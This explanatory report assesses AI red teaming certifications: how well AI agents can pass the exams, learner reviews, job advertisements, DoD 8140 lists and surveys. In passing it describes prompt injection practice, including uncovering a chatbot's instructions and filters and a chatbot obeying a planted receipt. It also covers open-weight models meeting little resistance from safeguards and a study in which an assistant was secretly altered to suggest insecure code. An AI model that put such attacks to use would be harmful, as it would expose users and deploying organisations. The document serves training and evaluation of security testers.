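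Spending can also affect results. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models during one competition. OSAI candidates supply their own models, so they could gain from spending in the same way.

One argument against banning AI in exams is that professionals use it at work, so an exam without it tests an obsolete job. Security testers have always used software to speed up their work, and nobody expects them to scan thousands of machines by hand. Macaulay and colleagues distinguish older tools, which carried out a step the player had chosen, from agents, which can identify the weakness and plan the whole attack, leaving the player to check the result.

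There is some evidence that people still need skill to benefit from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The differences between the two groups in completing whole attacks were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

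*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) likewise found that poor prompting and gaps in people's knowledge often held teams back. This supports the view that skill matters when people work with AI. But it also suggests that an agent might do better on its own, in which case a pass would show even less about the candidate.

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues ended in January 2026, and its models were far weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The models also refused some requests from half of the participants with AI. Safeguards may still limit what candidates can do with the strongest public models, but some candidates could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI tested two such models in mid-2026 and met little resistance from safeguards. It estimated that the better one was four to seven months behind the leading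 closed models, though that model stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match the Astra models in the first half of 2027, although AISI cautions that they may not repeat the latest jumps in ability.

If 30% of candidates were competent, as in the earlier calculation, and AI help raised the pass rate to 95% for them and 80% for everyone else, only 34% of those who passed would be competent. The argument that exams should resemble real work justifies letting candidates use AI, but not setting an exam that AI could pass alone.

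Providers could check for this by running a strong agent through each new exam and publishing its score. They could then give more marks for the tasks it does badly, which the evidence from Lin and colleagues suggests would include rejecting false findings. Macaulay and colleagues also warn that models can return confident wrong answers, which inexperienced players may follow without noticing the error. Providers could include secure systems that look vulnerable and deduct points from candidates who report them as weak. The OSAI exam contains two machines without deliberate weaknesses, but they carry no points.

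A proposed certification for AI agents already uses this approach. *Adversarial Cyber Agent Proof*, from the security company CodeWall, describes a test that includes applications with no flaws and penalises false alarms. Any agent that attacks a system outside the agreed scope fails. CodeWall matches the test's levels to human certifications such as the OSCP, but offers no evidence that they are equivalent.

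Providers could also offer separate exams with and without AI, since Macaulay and colleagues argue that the right rule on AI depends on a competition's purpose. OffSec does something close to this by banning chatbots in the OSCP and encouraging AI in the OSAI. An OSCP pass is better evidence of what someone can do alone, and an OSAI pass is better evidence of what they can do with current tools. An employer hiring someone to supervise agents has reason to want both, because a person who can't do the work unaided may not notice when an agent gets it wrong.

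### Outside help and leaked questions

Passing an unsupervised exam also does not show that the certificate holder did the work. Hack The Box's week-long COAE and TryHackMe's AI1 have no proctor, so a candidate could get help from a more experienced friend or pay someone to take the exam. Providers do not appear to publish figures on how often this happens.

Even a modest amount of cheating could make a pass weaker evidence of skill. If outside help raised the pass rate among candidates who aren't competent from 10% to 25%, the share of passing candidates who are competent would fall from 77% to 58%. Proctoring makes it harder to get help from other people, but it cannot stop a candidate from studying a leaked solution beforehand.

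Leaks probably damage practical exams more than question-based exams. A certifier with a large question bank can easily replace a leaked question, but a practical exam may have only a few machines, and replacing them means designing and testing a new network. Requiring a detailed report stops candidates who have obtained only the flags, but it is much less effective against someone who has a complete walkthrough and can repeat each step to produce the screenshots.

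AI could make leaked exam solutions more harmful. Macaulay and colleagues observe that challenges which resist AI stop doing so once someone publishes a solution, because models learn from write-ups. A leaked solution could therefore help candidates who never looked for it, because their AI assistants may have learned from it.

Employers can easily run their own check by giving an applicant an unfamiliar practice chatbot for an hour and asking them to explain each step, including why they believe or reject what their AI tools report. Someone who passed with a friend's help or a leaked walkthrough would probably struggle.

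## What learners and classroom studies report

People who have taken the courses can describe things that syllabuses and exam rules leave out, such as which lessons are hard to follow and which labs waste time. But there are few reviews, and nearly all come from people who finished or passed. In classroom studies, researchers can ask students what they think of the training and can also observe what they do after it.

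### Mathematics as the main obstacle

Belt (Felix Billières) wrote his account of Hack The Box's COAE during an internship on a purple team, which combines attack and defence. He had already researched MCP, and most of his penetration testing skills carried over because he still had to map the system, find where it trusted the wrong input, combine small weaknesses and write up the result. He found the mathematics of attacking models harder, and Hack The Box's lessons did not always make it clear, so he looked for explanations elsewhere.

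The rest became easier once Belt realised that evasion attacks use the same mathematics as training but change the input instead of the model's weights. He advises learners to work through the main formulas by hand and then write at least one attack from a blank page. In his view, someone who can only run the lab's code does not understand the attack yet.

Two other learners finished the same path but did not report on the exam. 0xhackerfren took about two months alongside other commitments. The other, who has a background in cybersecurity rather than mathematics, rated each module out of five stars in *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*. Both praise the path overall but disagree about its more mathematical modules.

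| Module | Hack The Box's difficulty rating | *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* | 0xhackerfren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data attacks | Hard | Four stars; dense but important | The first real roadblock |
| Evasion: foundations | Medium | Four stars; the best of the three evasion modules | Great for building intuition |
| Evasion: first-order attacks | Hard | Three stars; hard to follow even after several readings | Baffling at first, but worth the struggle |
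| Evasion: sparsity attacks | Hard | Two stars; mentally draining | Very tough, but "transformative" |
| Privacy | Medium | One star; the weakest module | Informative, but deserved a Hard rating |

The three lowest-rated modules contain 72 of the path's 230 sections, or nearly a third. The reviewer attributes the evasion modules' low scores to personal background, not the quality of the teaching. The privacy module's final exercise is slow because learners have to retrain models repeatedly. Someone who only wants to test systems like the travel insurer's chatbot might consider these modules unnecessary, but Hack The Box requires COAE candidates to complete them.

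Both learners had chatbots explain the mathematics to them. The star-rating reviewer also used a language model to help write code for some of the final exercises, and calls such help almost mandatory for working efficiently. The reviewer also offers to help readers obtain flags. Employers therefore have good reason to give completed modules little weight unless the learner can explain the work.

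### Disagreement about how hard the exams are

The three accounts of the SecOps Group's C-AI/MLPen seem to disagree about how hard the exam is. m8sec calls it "very straightforward", and 1337 found it relatively straightforward after taking the mock exam. Sapariya warns that it is not easy and does not suit beginners.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference, because the four-hour exam comes without a course, and candidates who hadn't practised would have to learn the subject while taking it. m8sec practised on Gandalf, Crucible and another lab platform, and focused on working out a model's instructions and filters before trying to defeat them. Sapariya used Gandalf and PortSwigger's labs.

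The harshest review is of Practical DevSecOps' CAISP. In *Making frogs purr*, a tester who has simulated attacks on some of Australia's largest companies says candidates could pass the exam by copying from the course labs. Three of the five challenges required little more than installing a tool and running one command. The reviewer suspects that the company wants everyone to pass and advertise the course on LinkedIn, but offers no evidence for this.

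Experienced testers often find exams easy, but this complaint is also about the exam's design. If candidates can copy the answers from the labs, the exam cannot show which of them understand the attacks. The review may describe an older version of the exam, since the reviewer took the course when there were few alternatives.

The reviewer also says the exam is unproctored, which contradicts the company's comparison guide, and was annoyed when the company asked for a passport before issuing the certificate. An identity check at that stage cannot confirm that the person receiving the certificate did the work.

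The same reviewer found NVIDIA's much cheaper course on adversarial machine learning far more demanding. It involved reading research papers, turning formulas into code and fixing errors in software that runs on graphics processors. By the end, the reviewer had reconstructed a model's training data and made an image classifier mistake frogs for cats. The reviewer described finishing it as "bliss".

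In *Passed SecAI+ Perfect Score*, a post on CompTIA's own forum, the educator Ruiz Marquez describes his experience with SecAI+, CompTIA's more defensive exam. He prepared with the company's study package and TryHackMe's AI path. He warns against studying only from the exam outline, as some forum members say they did, but concedes that this may be enough to pass. If so, a SecAI+ certificate does not show that its holder has done any of the practical work he considers the best part of the preparation.

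### Realism and faults in the labs

Learners tend to find labs on whole applications more realistic than labs on isolated models. *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* describes the language models in the prompt injection module as simplified and unlike those that companies deploy, but still good enough to show how a small change in wording can alter the output. The same review gives five stars to the module on applications and MCP, where the obvious attack often fails and learners have to consider the whole system. 0xhackerfren likewise thinks testers will encounter combinations of ordinary web flaws and language models at work.

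Ruiz Marquez was most enthusiastic about the 17 live labs in CompTIA's package, which include setting up and securing a model on Microsoft's cloud service. The package also has 19 activities in which AI agents guide the learner through a task, mark the answer and offer another attempt.

The CAISP course advertised more than 100 videos and 50 labs, but *Making frogs purr* describes them as padded. The reviewer still thought some labs were excellent, especially those that taught learners to build language-model and RAG applications from first principles.

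Most of the faults reviewers report are irritating rather than serious. NVIDIA's reviewer found spelling and grammar mistakes in the material and, nervous about the lab's time limit, suggested downloading the exercises and working offline. Hack The Box learners recommend training models on a personal computer because the course's virtual machine is too slow. OffSec told students on its OSAI course, AI-300, that browser access was temporarily unavailable and that they would have to connect through a private network.

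A more fundamental problem is deciding which answers a lab should accept. Paul Campbell's offensive security team at Cisco tried the course before its full release. In OffSec's *Preparing for AI Security Testing Through the OSAI*, he says answers are difficult to standardise when several approaches can produce a valid result. Suppose one learner gets the insurer's chatbot to reveal a customer's address and another gets it to change the address. Both have found a serious weakness, but a lab that accepts only a particular string would mark one of them wrong.

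### Whether the training helped at work

Campbell gives the most detailed account. Nearly every product his team tested had gained an AI component, and the team ranged from beginners to people with 10 to 15 years' experience. He wanted them to share a method so that they could say what they had checked and why. He reports that the course made them more confident and spared Cisco from hiring a separate team for AI.

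OffSec's account is useful evidence that an experienced team found the course relevant, but much weaker evidence that the team became better at finding weaknesses, because OffSec does not compare the team's results before and after training. The team members had also not yet earned the certification. OffSec interprets their wish for more time in the training as enthusiasm, but it could equally mean they had too little time to absorb the material.

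1337 recommends the C-AI/MLPen to penetration testers who are about to assess their first application that uses a language model. 1337 would never pay the full fee, but thought the certification was worth a weekend's study at an 80% discount.

Belt began building a collection of attack tools while preparing for the COAE, partly to avoid rewriting the same code. He and the two reviewers of Hack The Box's path consider the material relevant to real systems, but none of them describes a weakness in a client's system that the training helped them find.

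### Missing failures and restrictions on reviewers

No one seems to have published an independent review of the OSAI yet, or an account of failing either the OSAI or the COAE. Most of the easily found information about EC-Council's COASP comes from the company itself, resellers and training partners.

Candidates sometimes write about failing older exams. In *HTB CPTS Exam*, ch4os1 reports failing Hack The Box's general penetration testing exam with seven of 14 flags and immediately buying a second attempt. More often, candidates disclose a failure only after they have passed. *OSCP Exam Review* (2026), which describes a failed first attempt in December 2025, appeared after its author had passed.

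On the SEC536 page by Nethercott and Douglas, Oana-Catalina Mihai makes the same criticism of success stories. She had noticed that people usually share stories that "put them in a good light", and chose to write about failing an exam. That exam was for SEC401, a general security course, so her story is not evidence about SEC536.

Published reviews can overstate an exam's pass rate if people who pass are more likely to write one. Suppose 200 people take an exam and half of them pass. If 10% of those who pass and 2% of those who fail write a review, there will be ten reviews from people who passed and two from people who failed. The pass rate among reviewers would be 83%, compared with 50% among everyone who took the exam.

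The lack of failure stories about a new exam therefore says little about its difficulty. If 50 people had failed and each had a 2% chance of writing about it, the chance that none had done so would be:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Publishing rules also limit what successful candidates can say. According to Belt, Hack The Box forbids them from publishing exam content or solutions to its paid modules. It threatens legal action and reserves the right to revoke credentials and reveal the identities of anonymous account holders. SpecterOps' guide to the OSCP labs was checked by its author against OffSec's copyright policies before publication.

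These rules protect exams from leaks, which would make a pass less meaningful, but they also prevent outsiders from checking a reviewer's judgement. Belt can say that the COAE was demanding, but he cannot describe a task in enough detail for another tester to judge whether it resembled real work. Reviewers who hold the credential have another reason to be cautious, because the company can revoke it.

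Money may influence reviews as well. An employer paid for the CAISP reviewer's course, and an academic partnership covered Ruiz Marquez's study material and exam voucher, so neither had to decide whether the training was worth their own money. This makes their opinions on value less useful to people who would have to pay, though free access does not guarantee praise, as the CAISP review shows. Provider case studies are more biased, because OffSec chose which customer to interview and which remarks to publish.

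### Students who knew the risks and missed them

One classroom experiment shows why opinions about training are a poor substitute for testing what people do. *Aware but Unprepared*, by Park, Park and colleagues, surveyed 68 students in an undergraduate security class and analysed responses from the 61 who had used AI programming tools. Of these, 51 had already completed security coursework. About half said they distrusted the security of AI-written code.

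The researchers then gave the students two programming tasks and an AI assistant. They had secretly altered the assistant's model to suggest insecure code that ran without errors. In the first task, it suggested weak encryption. In the second, it suggested code that could have let an attacker run commands on the computer. The students could reject or change the suggestions, but the instructions did not mention security.

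Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure code on the first task and 60 did on the second. Distrust gave little protection, since 28 of the 31 students who had expressed it still submitted insecure encryption code.

Park and colleagues point out that all three students who avoided the first weakness had expressed distrust, and suggest that a critical attitude is a necessary first step. The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. If distrust had made no difference, the chance that all three would have come from the distrustful group is:

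(31 ÷ 61) × (30 ÷ 60) × (29 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.12

Afterwards, every student received a report that explained the weaknesses and revealed the deception. The researchers could match before-and-after survey answers for only 21 students. Among them, the number who distrusted the security of AI-written code rose from 10 to 15, and the number who gave no specific security reason for their opinion fell from eight to three.

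That is weak evidence of learning. The study had no comparison group, and the students answered the second survey after reading a report about how the assistant had misled them. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.033) in a test for an increase in distrust only. A test for a change in either direction would about double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers did not give the students another programming task, so it is unknown whether they became better at rejecting insecure code.

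The experiment does not show that trained testers would miss similar weaknesses, because testers look for them and the students were not told to. It is more relevant to testers who use AI to write their own scripts. It is also a reason for caution about the Cisco case study, because the increased confidence Campbell describes is an attitude, and the students' attitudes were a poor guide to what they did.

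### Courses and competitions without a measure of learning

Portland State University offered its course on language models and security twice in 2024. Feng and Baker-Robinson describe the exercises in detail but do not report how much the students learned. They refer readers to a video about the results of offering the course. Many of the exercises have known correct answers so that students can check a model's work. Instructors could use similar exercises to test students before and after the course.

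Competitions produce more data on performance. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 and z4nn, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest run by Hack The Box and HackerOne, a bug bounty company. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part in at least some of its 11 challenges. The organisers wanted to find out which attacks and defences worked. That helps people who design labs, but it doesn't show how much players learned, because those who solved many challenges may have arrived with more skill.

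Research on hands-on security training in general is older than research on AI security training. Park and colleagues cite several earlier papers as evidence that capture-the-flag competitions and similar exercises deepen students' understanding, but they give no figures. Even a large benefit might not carry over to AI systems, where the same attack may succeed once and then fail.

### What a fair test of a certification would involve

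None of these reviews and studies compares people who hold an AI red teaming certification with similar people who don't. Comparing holders with non-holders in general would be misleading, because people who choose to take a difficult exam are probably keener and more experienced to begin with.

Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning applicants to start a course immediately or several months later. Both groups would test the same unfamiliar chatbot before the second group started, and assessors would mark the reports without knowing which group each person was in. The marking should also penalise false alarms. Researchers could later check whether people who passed the exam had done better on the task than those who failed.

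Suppose half of the untrained group in such a trial found a planted weakness, and training raised the share to 70%. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That size seems realistic, since the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which randomly assigned access to AI instead of training, had 157 participants. An employer that trains its testers in batches could run a smaller version cheaply by choosing the first batch at random and testing everyone before the second batch begins.

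## What job advertisements and official skill lists ask for

A certification can help someone get hired if employers ask for it, even if nobody has shown that it makes people better at the job. Job advertisements are the most direct public record of what employers ask for. In 2026 many of them mention prompt injection and AI agents, but hardly any seem to name the new AI certifications. Official lists can also make a credential necessary, but no AI testing exam appears to be on the US Department of Defense's list yet.

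### One hundred advertisements from April 2026

*I Analyzed 100 AI Cybersecurity Job Postings So You Don't Have To* (Josh, 2026) is a manual review of 100 advertisements on the job site Indeed for security jobs in which AI was central. CISSP, a broad certification for experienced security staff, appeared in 24 of them. The OSCP and EC-Council's Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) appeared mainly in advertisements for offensive roles, but Josh gives no figures for them. Josh lists none of the AI red teaming certifications.

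The skills behind those certifications appear in advertisements much more often than the certifications themselves. Josh found prompt injection or LLM security in 45% of the advertisements, AI agents in 40%, RAG in 23% and adversarial machine learning in about 20%. This suggests that courses on applications and agents match the advertised jobs better than Hack The Box's more mathematical path.

However, most of these jobs involve building or defending systems. Josh describes AI as still "emerging" in red teaming and gives only one example, an incident response job. Employers may want staff who understand prompt injection without planning to pay anyone to attack their chatbots.

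The percentages are also rough. Josh reports that 30% of the advertisements mention LLMs but 45% mention LLM security or prompt injection, and does not explain why the second figure is higher. Josh also belongs to a training community that sells an AI security course, and recommends it in the article. Only seven of the 100 jobs were entry-level, so a beginner would probably need more than a certification to get one.

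Even if none of the 100 advertisements named a particular AI exam, a few employers elsewhere could be asking for it. If 3% of all such advertisements named the exam, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The count therefore makes widespread demand unlikely, but not occasional demand. It also came very early, before anyone could take the OSAI exam.

### Searching for a certification by name

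In June, four months after CompTIA launched SecAI+, a recruiter also looked for the certification in live job advertisements and found that it barely appeared (The Career Compass, *Are Employers Actually Hiring for SecAI+?*, 2026). A search for AI security as a skill, however, returned tens of thousands of jobs on LinkedIn, and about 2,000 jobs on Indeed had "AI security engineer" in the title.

The LinkedIn figure probably exaggerates the difference, because a broad search also returns loosely related jobs. But SecAI+ comes from one of the best-known certifiers in IT, so if employers were not asking for it by name, they were probably not asking for smaller companies' exams either.

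The same recruiter warns that most employers use software to score applications against the exact words in the advertisement. If so, an applicant who writes only "OSAI" may get no credit from software that searches for "prompt injection". Holders of a new certification can reduce this risk by listing the skills it covers.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. These figures include skill in using AI as well as in securing it, so they are a poor measure of demand for testers.

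Security Careers Help's *What 640 Cybersecurity Job Postings Reveal* (2026) includes 35 AI red teaming jobs and 44 conventional penetration testing jobs from the first quarter of 2026. The search terms used to collect the sample over-represent AI jobs, so the counts can't be used to compare the sizes of the two markets. They do show that employers were already advertising AI red teaming as a separate job.

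### What employers wanted from testers in 2022

*What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (Ullah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows which certifications employers associate with testing. It analyses 12,161 security advertisements collected in June and July 2022 from four job sites, including Dice in the US and Seek in Australia. Because the advertisements predate ChatGPT's release, the study cannot show demand for AI testing.

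The table uses their counts for eight kinds of security job, from analysts to managers. CISM is a certification for security managers.

| Certification | Mentions in tester advertisements | Share of all certification mentions for testers | Testers' share of the certification's mentions across all eight jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP | 136 | 25% | 19% |
| CISM | 86 | 15% | 20% |
| OSCP | 81 | 15% | 51% |
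| CEH | 42 | 8% | 20% |

When advertising for testers, employers mentioned CISSP more often than the other three certifications, but they mentioned it for the other roles too. The OSCP was the only one they associated mainly with testing, since about half its mentions were in tester advertisements. The new AI exams would have to build a similar association, and the OSCP had been on the market for 15 years by the time of this study.

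The 15% figure for the OSCP in tester advertisements must be its share of the 555 certification mentions, not the share of advertisements that asked for it. Ullah and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of advertisements, but the tester figures add up to 100% across 13 certifications. An advertisement that names three certifications therefore counts three times.

Ullah and colleagues also report that 50.2% of all the advertisements expected some certification, but this figure is probably wrong too. The totals in their certification table match those in their technical skills table row by row. The individual job sites' CISSP counts, for example, add up to 1,190, not the 995 in the certification table. Adding the table's totals and dividing by 12,161 gives 50.3%, so the published percentage seems to come from the same mistake.

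### Five advertisements for AI red teamers

Employers treat certifications very differently in their advertisements. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Red Team Specialist*, who tests how much the company's models could help attackers and whether its safeguards hold, lists no certification or degree. Applicants need depth in either cybersecurity or evaluating AI models, and enough knowledge of the other to work across both. The salary is $198,000 to $320,000, plus equity.

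OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Team Engineer for LLMs* (2025) advertises a part-time remote contract that pays $40 an hour for less than 20 hours a week. Applicants need a degree in a related field and at least one recognised certification in cybersecurity or red teaming, with a public Credential.net link for verification. The certification does not have to be about AI, so an OSCP should be enough.

The lower-paid job therefore has the stricter formal requirements. Even the bottom of OpenAI's range comes to about $95 an hour over a standard working year of 2,080 hours. The difference in requirements may be because OpenTrain recruits strangers around the world for short contracts, and checking a link costs much less than a long interview. OpenAI has more reason to spend time testing applicants' skills directly, because a bad choice would cost it far more.

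Other employers list certifications as an advantage. Virtual Vocations' *Senior Red Team AI Security Engineer* lists the CEH, the OSCP, OffSec's more advanced OSEP or "similar" as preferred certifications. This may be the same job as *Senior Red Team AI Security Engineer (Remote)* (2026), which BILH, a US hospital group, advertised in January. DigitalHire's *AI Security Engineer* is a client-facing red team job, and its preferred certifications include the OSCP and two in web security, OffSec's OSWA and PortSwigger's BSCP.

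Josh describes a fifth example, from the accounting and consulting firm Crowe. The engineer would simulate prompt injection and assess attacks on RAG systems, which is similar to testing the travel insurer's chatbot. Crowe wanted CISSP and two Microsoft certifications, one in cloud security (AZ-500) and one in building AI systems (AI-102).

| Job | Certifications | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team Specialist (OpenAI) | None named | Absent |
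| AI Red Team Engineer for LLMs (OpenTrain AI) | Any recognised one in cybersecurity or red teaming | Required |
| Senior Red Team AI Security Engineer (Virtual Vocations) | CEH, OSCP, OSEP or similar | Preferred |
| AI Security Engineer, red team (DigitalHire) | OSCP, OSWA, BSCP and others | Preferred |
| AI Security Engineer (Crowe, described by Josh) | CISSP, AZ-500, AI-102 | Wanted, but Josh does not say how firmly |

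None of the five advertisements names a certification in attacking AI. The employers seem to be relying on older credentials that cover the conventional part of the job, though where an advertisement says "or similar", an applicant could offer an OSAI or COAE instead. Five advertisements are too few to show what is typical, and none is clearly from a bank or a government contractor, which may have stricter rules.

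Advertisements also show only what employers say they want. OpenAI may be impressed by an OSCP it did not ask for, and an employer that prefers one may hire someone without it. A new certification that no advertisement mentions could still come up in an interview. To find out how much certifications matter, researchers would need to compare the people hired with those rejected, or ask both groups what the interviewers discussed.

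### Work that the courses barely teach

In the same advertisements, OpenAI wants "repeatable measurement" and statistically grounded analysis, and expects its testers to judge whether a dangerous capability is reliable enough to matter. OpenTrain wants attacks packaged as tests that a program can run and mark automatically. Both employers therefore want testers who can measure how often an attack works, which is the skill most clearly missing from the paid syllabuses.

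For the insurer, this could mean testing the chatbot with the planted receipt 50 times, recording that it obeyed the receipt 12 times, and giving the developers a script to repeat the test after every change. An applicant who showed an employer such a script would also demonstrate programming skill, which both OpenAI and OpenTrain require.

DigitalHire's advertisement also asks for people who have led client projects "from scoping through delivery" and can write reports for executives. C-Serv's *AI Offensive Security Engineer* (2026) is aimed at people frustrated by findings that stay in a slide deck and lead to no changes. The OffSec and Hack The Box exams test report writing but not the ability to agree a scope with a client.

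### Workforce frameworks and tester accreditation

Some requirements in job advertisements come from official documents. NIST's NICE framework, for example, describes the tasks, knowledge and skills for each cybersecurity work role, and employers can copy its wording into their advertisements. In NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026), a GIAC speaker reported survey results showing that workforce frameworks, including NICE, shape how 56% of organisations write job requirements, up from 46% a year earlier.

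NICE is a shared vocabulary, so matching a course to it is not official approval. For example, the US cybersecurity agency's training catalogue lists CISA's *Certified Master AI Security Professional (C-MAISP)* and links it to the framework. The listing helps people find the course but does not mean the agency accepts the credential as proof of skill.

Accreditation of testing companies can have a more direct effect. CREST, a non-profit body founded in the UK, accredits companies that sell penetration tests and runs its own exams for individual testers. Some clients buy only from accredited companies or ask for testers with particular CREST qualifications. An AI certification would not replace a required CREST qualification unless the client agreed.

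### The US Defense Department's list

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) probably has the strongest official requirement. Its 8140 programme assigns each cyber job a work role and specifies how people can qualify for it. According to SANS, the programme covers about 225,000 military, civilian and contractor positions, so being on its list of accepted certifications can be valuable to a certifier.

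Even there, staff can usually show the necessary knowledge through an approved course or a degree instead of an approved certification. They then have to demonstrate their ability on the job and complete 20 hours of further training a year. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026) counts 61 recognised certifications, 214 government courses and more than 3,500 colleges and universities.

Two work roles, Red Team Specialist and AI Test and Evaluation Specialist, are especially relevant to AI testing. But in September 2025, the DoD was still developing the lists of qualifications for the groups that contain them (DoD, 2025). Isnor gives the deadline for staff to qualify as 15 February 2027 in the red team's group and 15 February 2028 in the data and AI group. Providers of AI exams therefore have an opportunity to apply for inclusion in the lists, although the AI role may involve testing accuracy and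 reliability as much as security.

JakSecurity's *DoD Cert Requirements* lists the approved certifications, including the CEH, CompTIA's PenTest+ and GIAC's general penetration testing certification, the GPEN. The list does not include the OSCP or any AI testing credential, so a certification can be well known among private employers and still not count towards a military work role.

Most of the AI exams did not exist when version 2.1 of the list took effect on 19 September 2025, so their absence does not mean that the department rejected them. The department was updating the list twice a year, according to DoW CIO's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025), but in June 2026 version 2.1 was still the newest on the page for DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance* (2025).

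Contractors may face different rules. JakSecurity points out that a standard contract clause, revised in November 2025, still refers to the department's older 8570 list, which also has no AI testing credential. SANS reports a newer memo that gives contractors 18 months to comply with 8140. Until a contract changes, its wording is the safest guide to which certifications count.

### "Aligned" and "accepted"

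Providers often describe their courses as aligned with official frameworks, which can be mistaken for approval. EC-Council's *COASP Brochure* (2026) says the course teaches assessments "aligned to" several frameworks, including the department's test and evaluation practices. This describes the course's content and does not mean that the department accepts a COASP certificate as a qualification. Readers could easily assume that it does, because several of EC-Council's older certifications are on the 8140 list.

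ISACA's *CISA and CISM Recognized as Approved Qualifications for DoD Cyber Workforce* shows how an announcement is worded when a certification has been accepted. It states that the association's auditing and management certifications are on the approved list for authorised work roles, a claim anyone can check against the list.

Among the new AI certifications, SecAI+ has come closest to approval under DoD 8140. According to ANAB's *DoD 8140.03*, the Department of Defense requires certifications to have ANAB accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. In July 2026, CompTIA was still waiting for that accreditation and for confirmation of which 8140 roles SecAI+ would fit. CompTIA has since announced the accreditation, which makes SecAI+ an exception among the AI exams, but the announcement does not mention 8140.

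Accreditation makes SecAI+ eligible for the list but doesn't guarantee it a place. Approval by the department would not be official recognition of a credential in attacking AI systems, because SecAI+ mainly covers defence.

Anyone buying a certification for a defence job should ask the provider which 8140 work role it qualifies them for and at what level (basic, intermediate or advanced), then check the answer against the current list. A provider's claim that its course is "aligned" doesn't establish that it qualifies them for any role.

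## What surveys, prices and pay figures say about value

Job advertisements rarely name the new AI certifications, but employers may value a credential they don't ask for. In surveys, most managers call certifications important, while many security professionals say theirs made little difference to their careers. None of these surveys reports separate results for AI red teaming credentials, so they show only how employers and staff regard security certifications in general.

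### How employers use certifications

SANS and GIAC's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) is based on a survey of 947 people, more than half in North America. Of all respondents, 72% lead or manage security teams, 16% work in hiring or staff training, and 12% do both. SANS sells training and GIAC sells certifications, so both benefit if employers think that their staff lack skills and that certificates prove skill.

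When asked "Which Is a Greater Challenge for Your Organization?", 60% of respondents chose a gap in the current team's skills and 40% chose being unable to hire enough people. These answers rank the two problems but don't measure how serious either one is. When asked about the size of the skills gap, 33% called it minor and 19% said they had none, so a slight majority (52%) reported little or no gap.

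Certifications were the most common way to check skills, used by 64% of organisations, followed by skills assessments during hiring at 49%. 30% used practice platforms such as TryHackMe and Hack The Box, and 28% used project portfolios. In answer to another question, 58% called certifications very or extremely important.

But only 21% included certification among their top priorities when hiring. It came seventh, well behind technical capability (55%), work experience (46%) and attitude (37%). Certifications beat degrees by only 21% to 17%. SANS's press release, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), has a section headed "Certifications Surpass Academic Degrees as Top Hiring Signal" but leaves out the 21% figure.

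Employers reported many uses for certifications that have little to do with hiring. Certifications matter for promotions at 43% of organisations, for clients' requirements at 37% and for audits at 33%. SANS and GIAC suggest that certificates show technical ability to people who can't judge it themselves. The travel insurer's purchasing manager, for example, may have no other way to compare two companies offering to test the chatbot. This may be why 51% of organisations reimburse exam fees.

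GIAC uses the same survey to argue that organisations short of time and money can rely on certification, but the popularity of certifications doesn't show that they identify good testers.

About 23% of the survey's respondents said their organisation had created or filled a post for an AI red team specialist. This is the survey's most relevant finding on AI red teaming, but it concerns jobs rather than credentials.

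### What certificate holders say

IANS, an advisory company, and Artico Search, an executive recruiting firm, surveyed 515 security professionals. According to IANS's *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn’t What You Think* (2026), 79% held at least one certification, and 44% said certifications had little or no effect on their careers.

IANS's summary does not give the exact question or make clear whether the 44% is a share of everyone or only of certificate holders. If it is a share of all 515 and only holders answered, the proportion of holders who saw little benefit would be higher:

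44% ÷ 79% ≈ 56%

When respondents named certifications that had made a difference, 62% chose CISSP. CISM came second with 19%, and no offensive security certification appears in the published list. The list is rough because it includes ISC2 separately, at 15%, even though ISC2 awards the CISSP.

ISC2's own survey is much more favourable. For *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (2026), ISC2 surveyed 1,533 certificate holders between December 2025 and January 2026. Asked about certifications that aren't tied to one company's products, 67% called theirs very impactful and 29% somewhat impactful. Also, 67% said their certifications had raised their pay. Fewer than half (47%) strongly agreed that the benefits had justified the time and money, although another 38% somewhat agreed.

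ISC2 sells certifications, but its choice of respondents probably skews the results more than its commercial interest does. Everyone surveyed held a certification, and 91% of employed respondents were in managerial roles, so the survey likely misses people who earned a certificate and were never promoted. ISC2 warns that the results do not represent the wider profession.

The sponsors of the IANS survey have interests too. Artico earns money by finding candidates, so it gains if employers believe a list of certificates is a poor way to choose staff.

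### Why managers and holders can both be right

A certification can be useful to an employer as a filter and still give its holders little advantage over one another. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for five jobs, and 79 of them hold a certification, as in the IANS survey. If the employer ignores certifications, everyone has a 5% chance. If it considers only holders, each holder's chance is:

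5 ÷ 79 ≈ 6.3%

The employer has ruled out 21 applicants with almost no effort and may well call the certification very important. Certificate holders' chances have barely improved, and most are still rejected. The 21 applicants without a certificate are affected most, because they now have no chance.

Economists call the employer's side of this screening and the applicant's side signalling. Signalling here means paying for a credential to show a skill the employer can't easily see. The credential can help someone get a job even if the course taught them nothing, as long as skilled people find the exam easier to pass.

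A rare certification could be much more valuable. If only ten of the 100 applicants held it and the employer considered nobody else, each holder would have a 50% chance. But the employer has little reason to be that strict, because it would be rejecting 90 people, some of them probably excellent. The AI certifications are rare at present, but many employers may not recognise them, and holders can't count on a benefit until employers know what the exams test.

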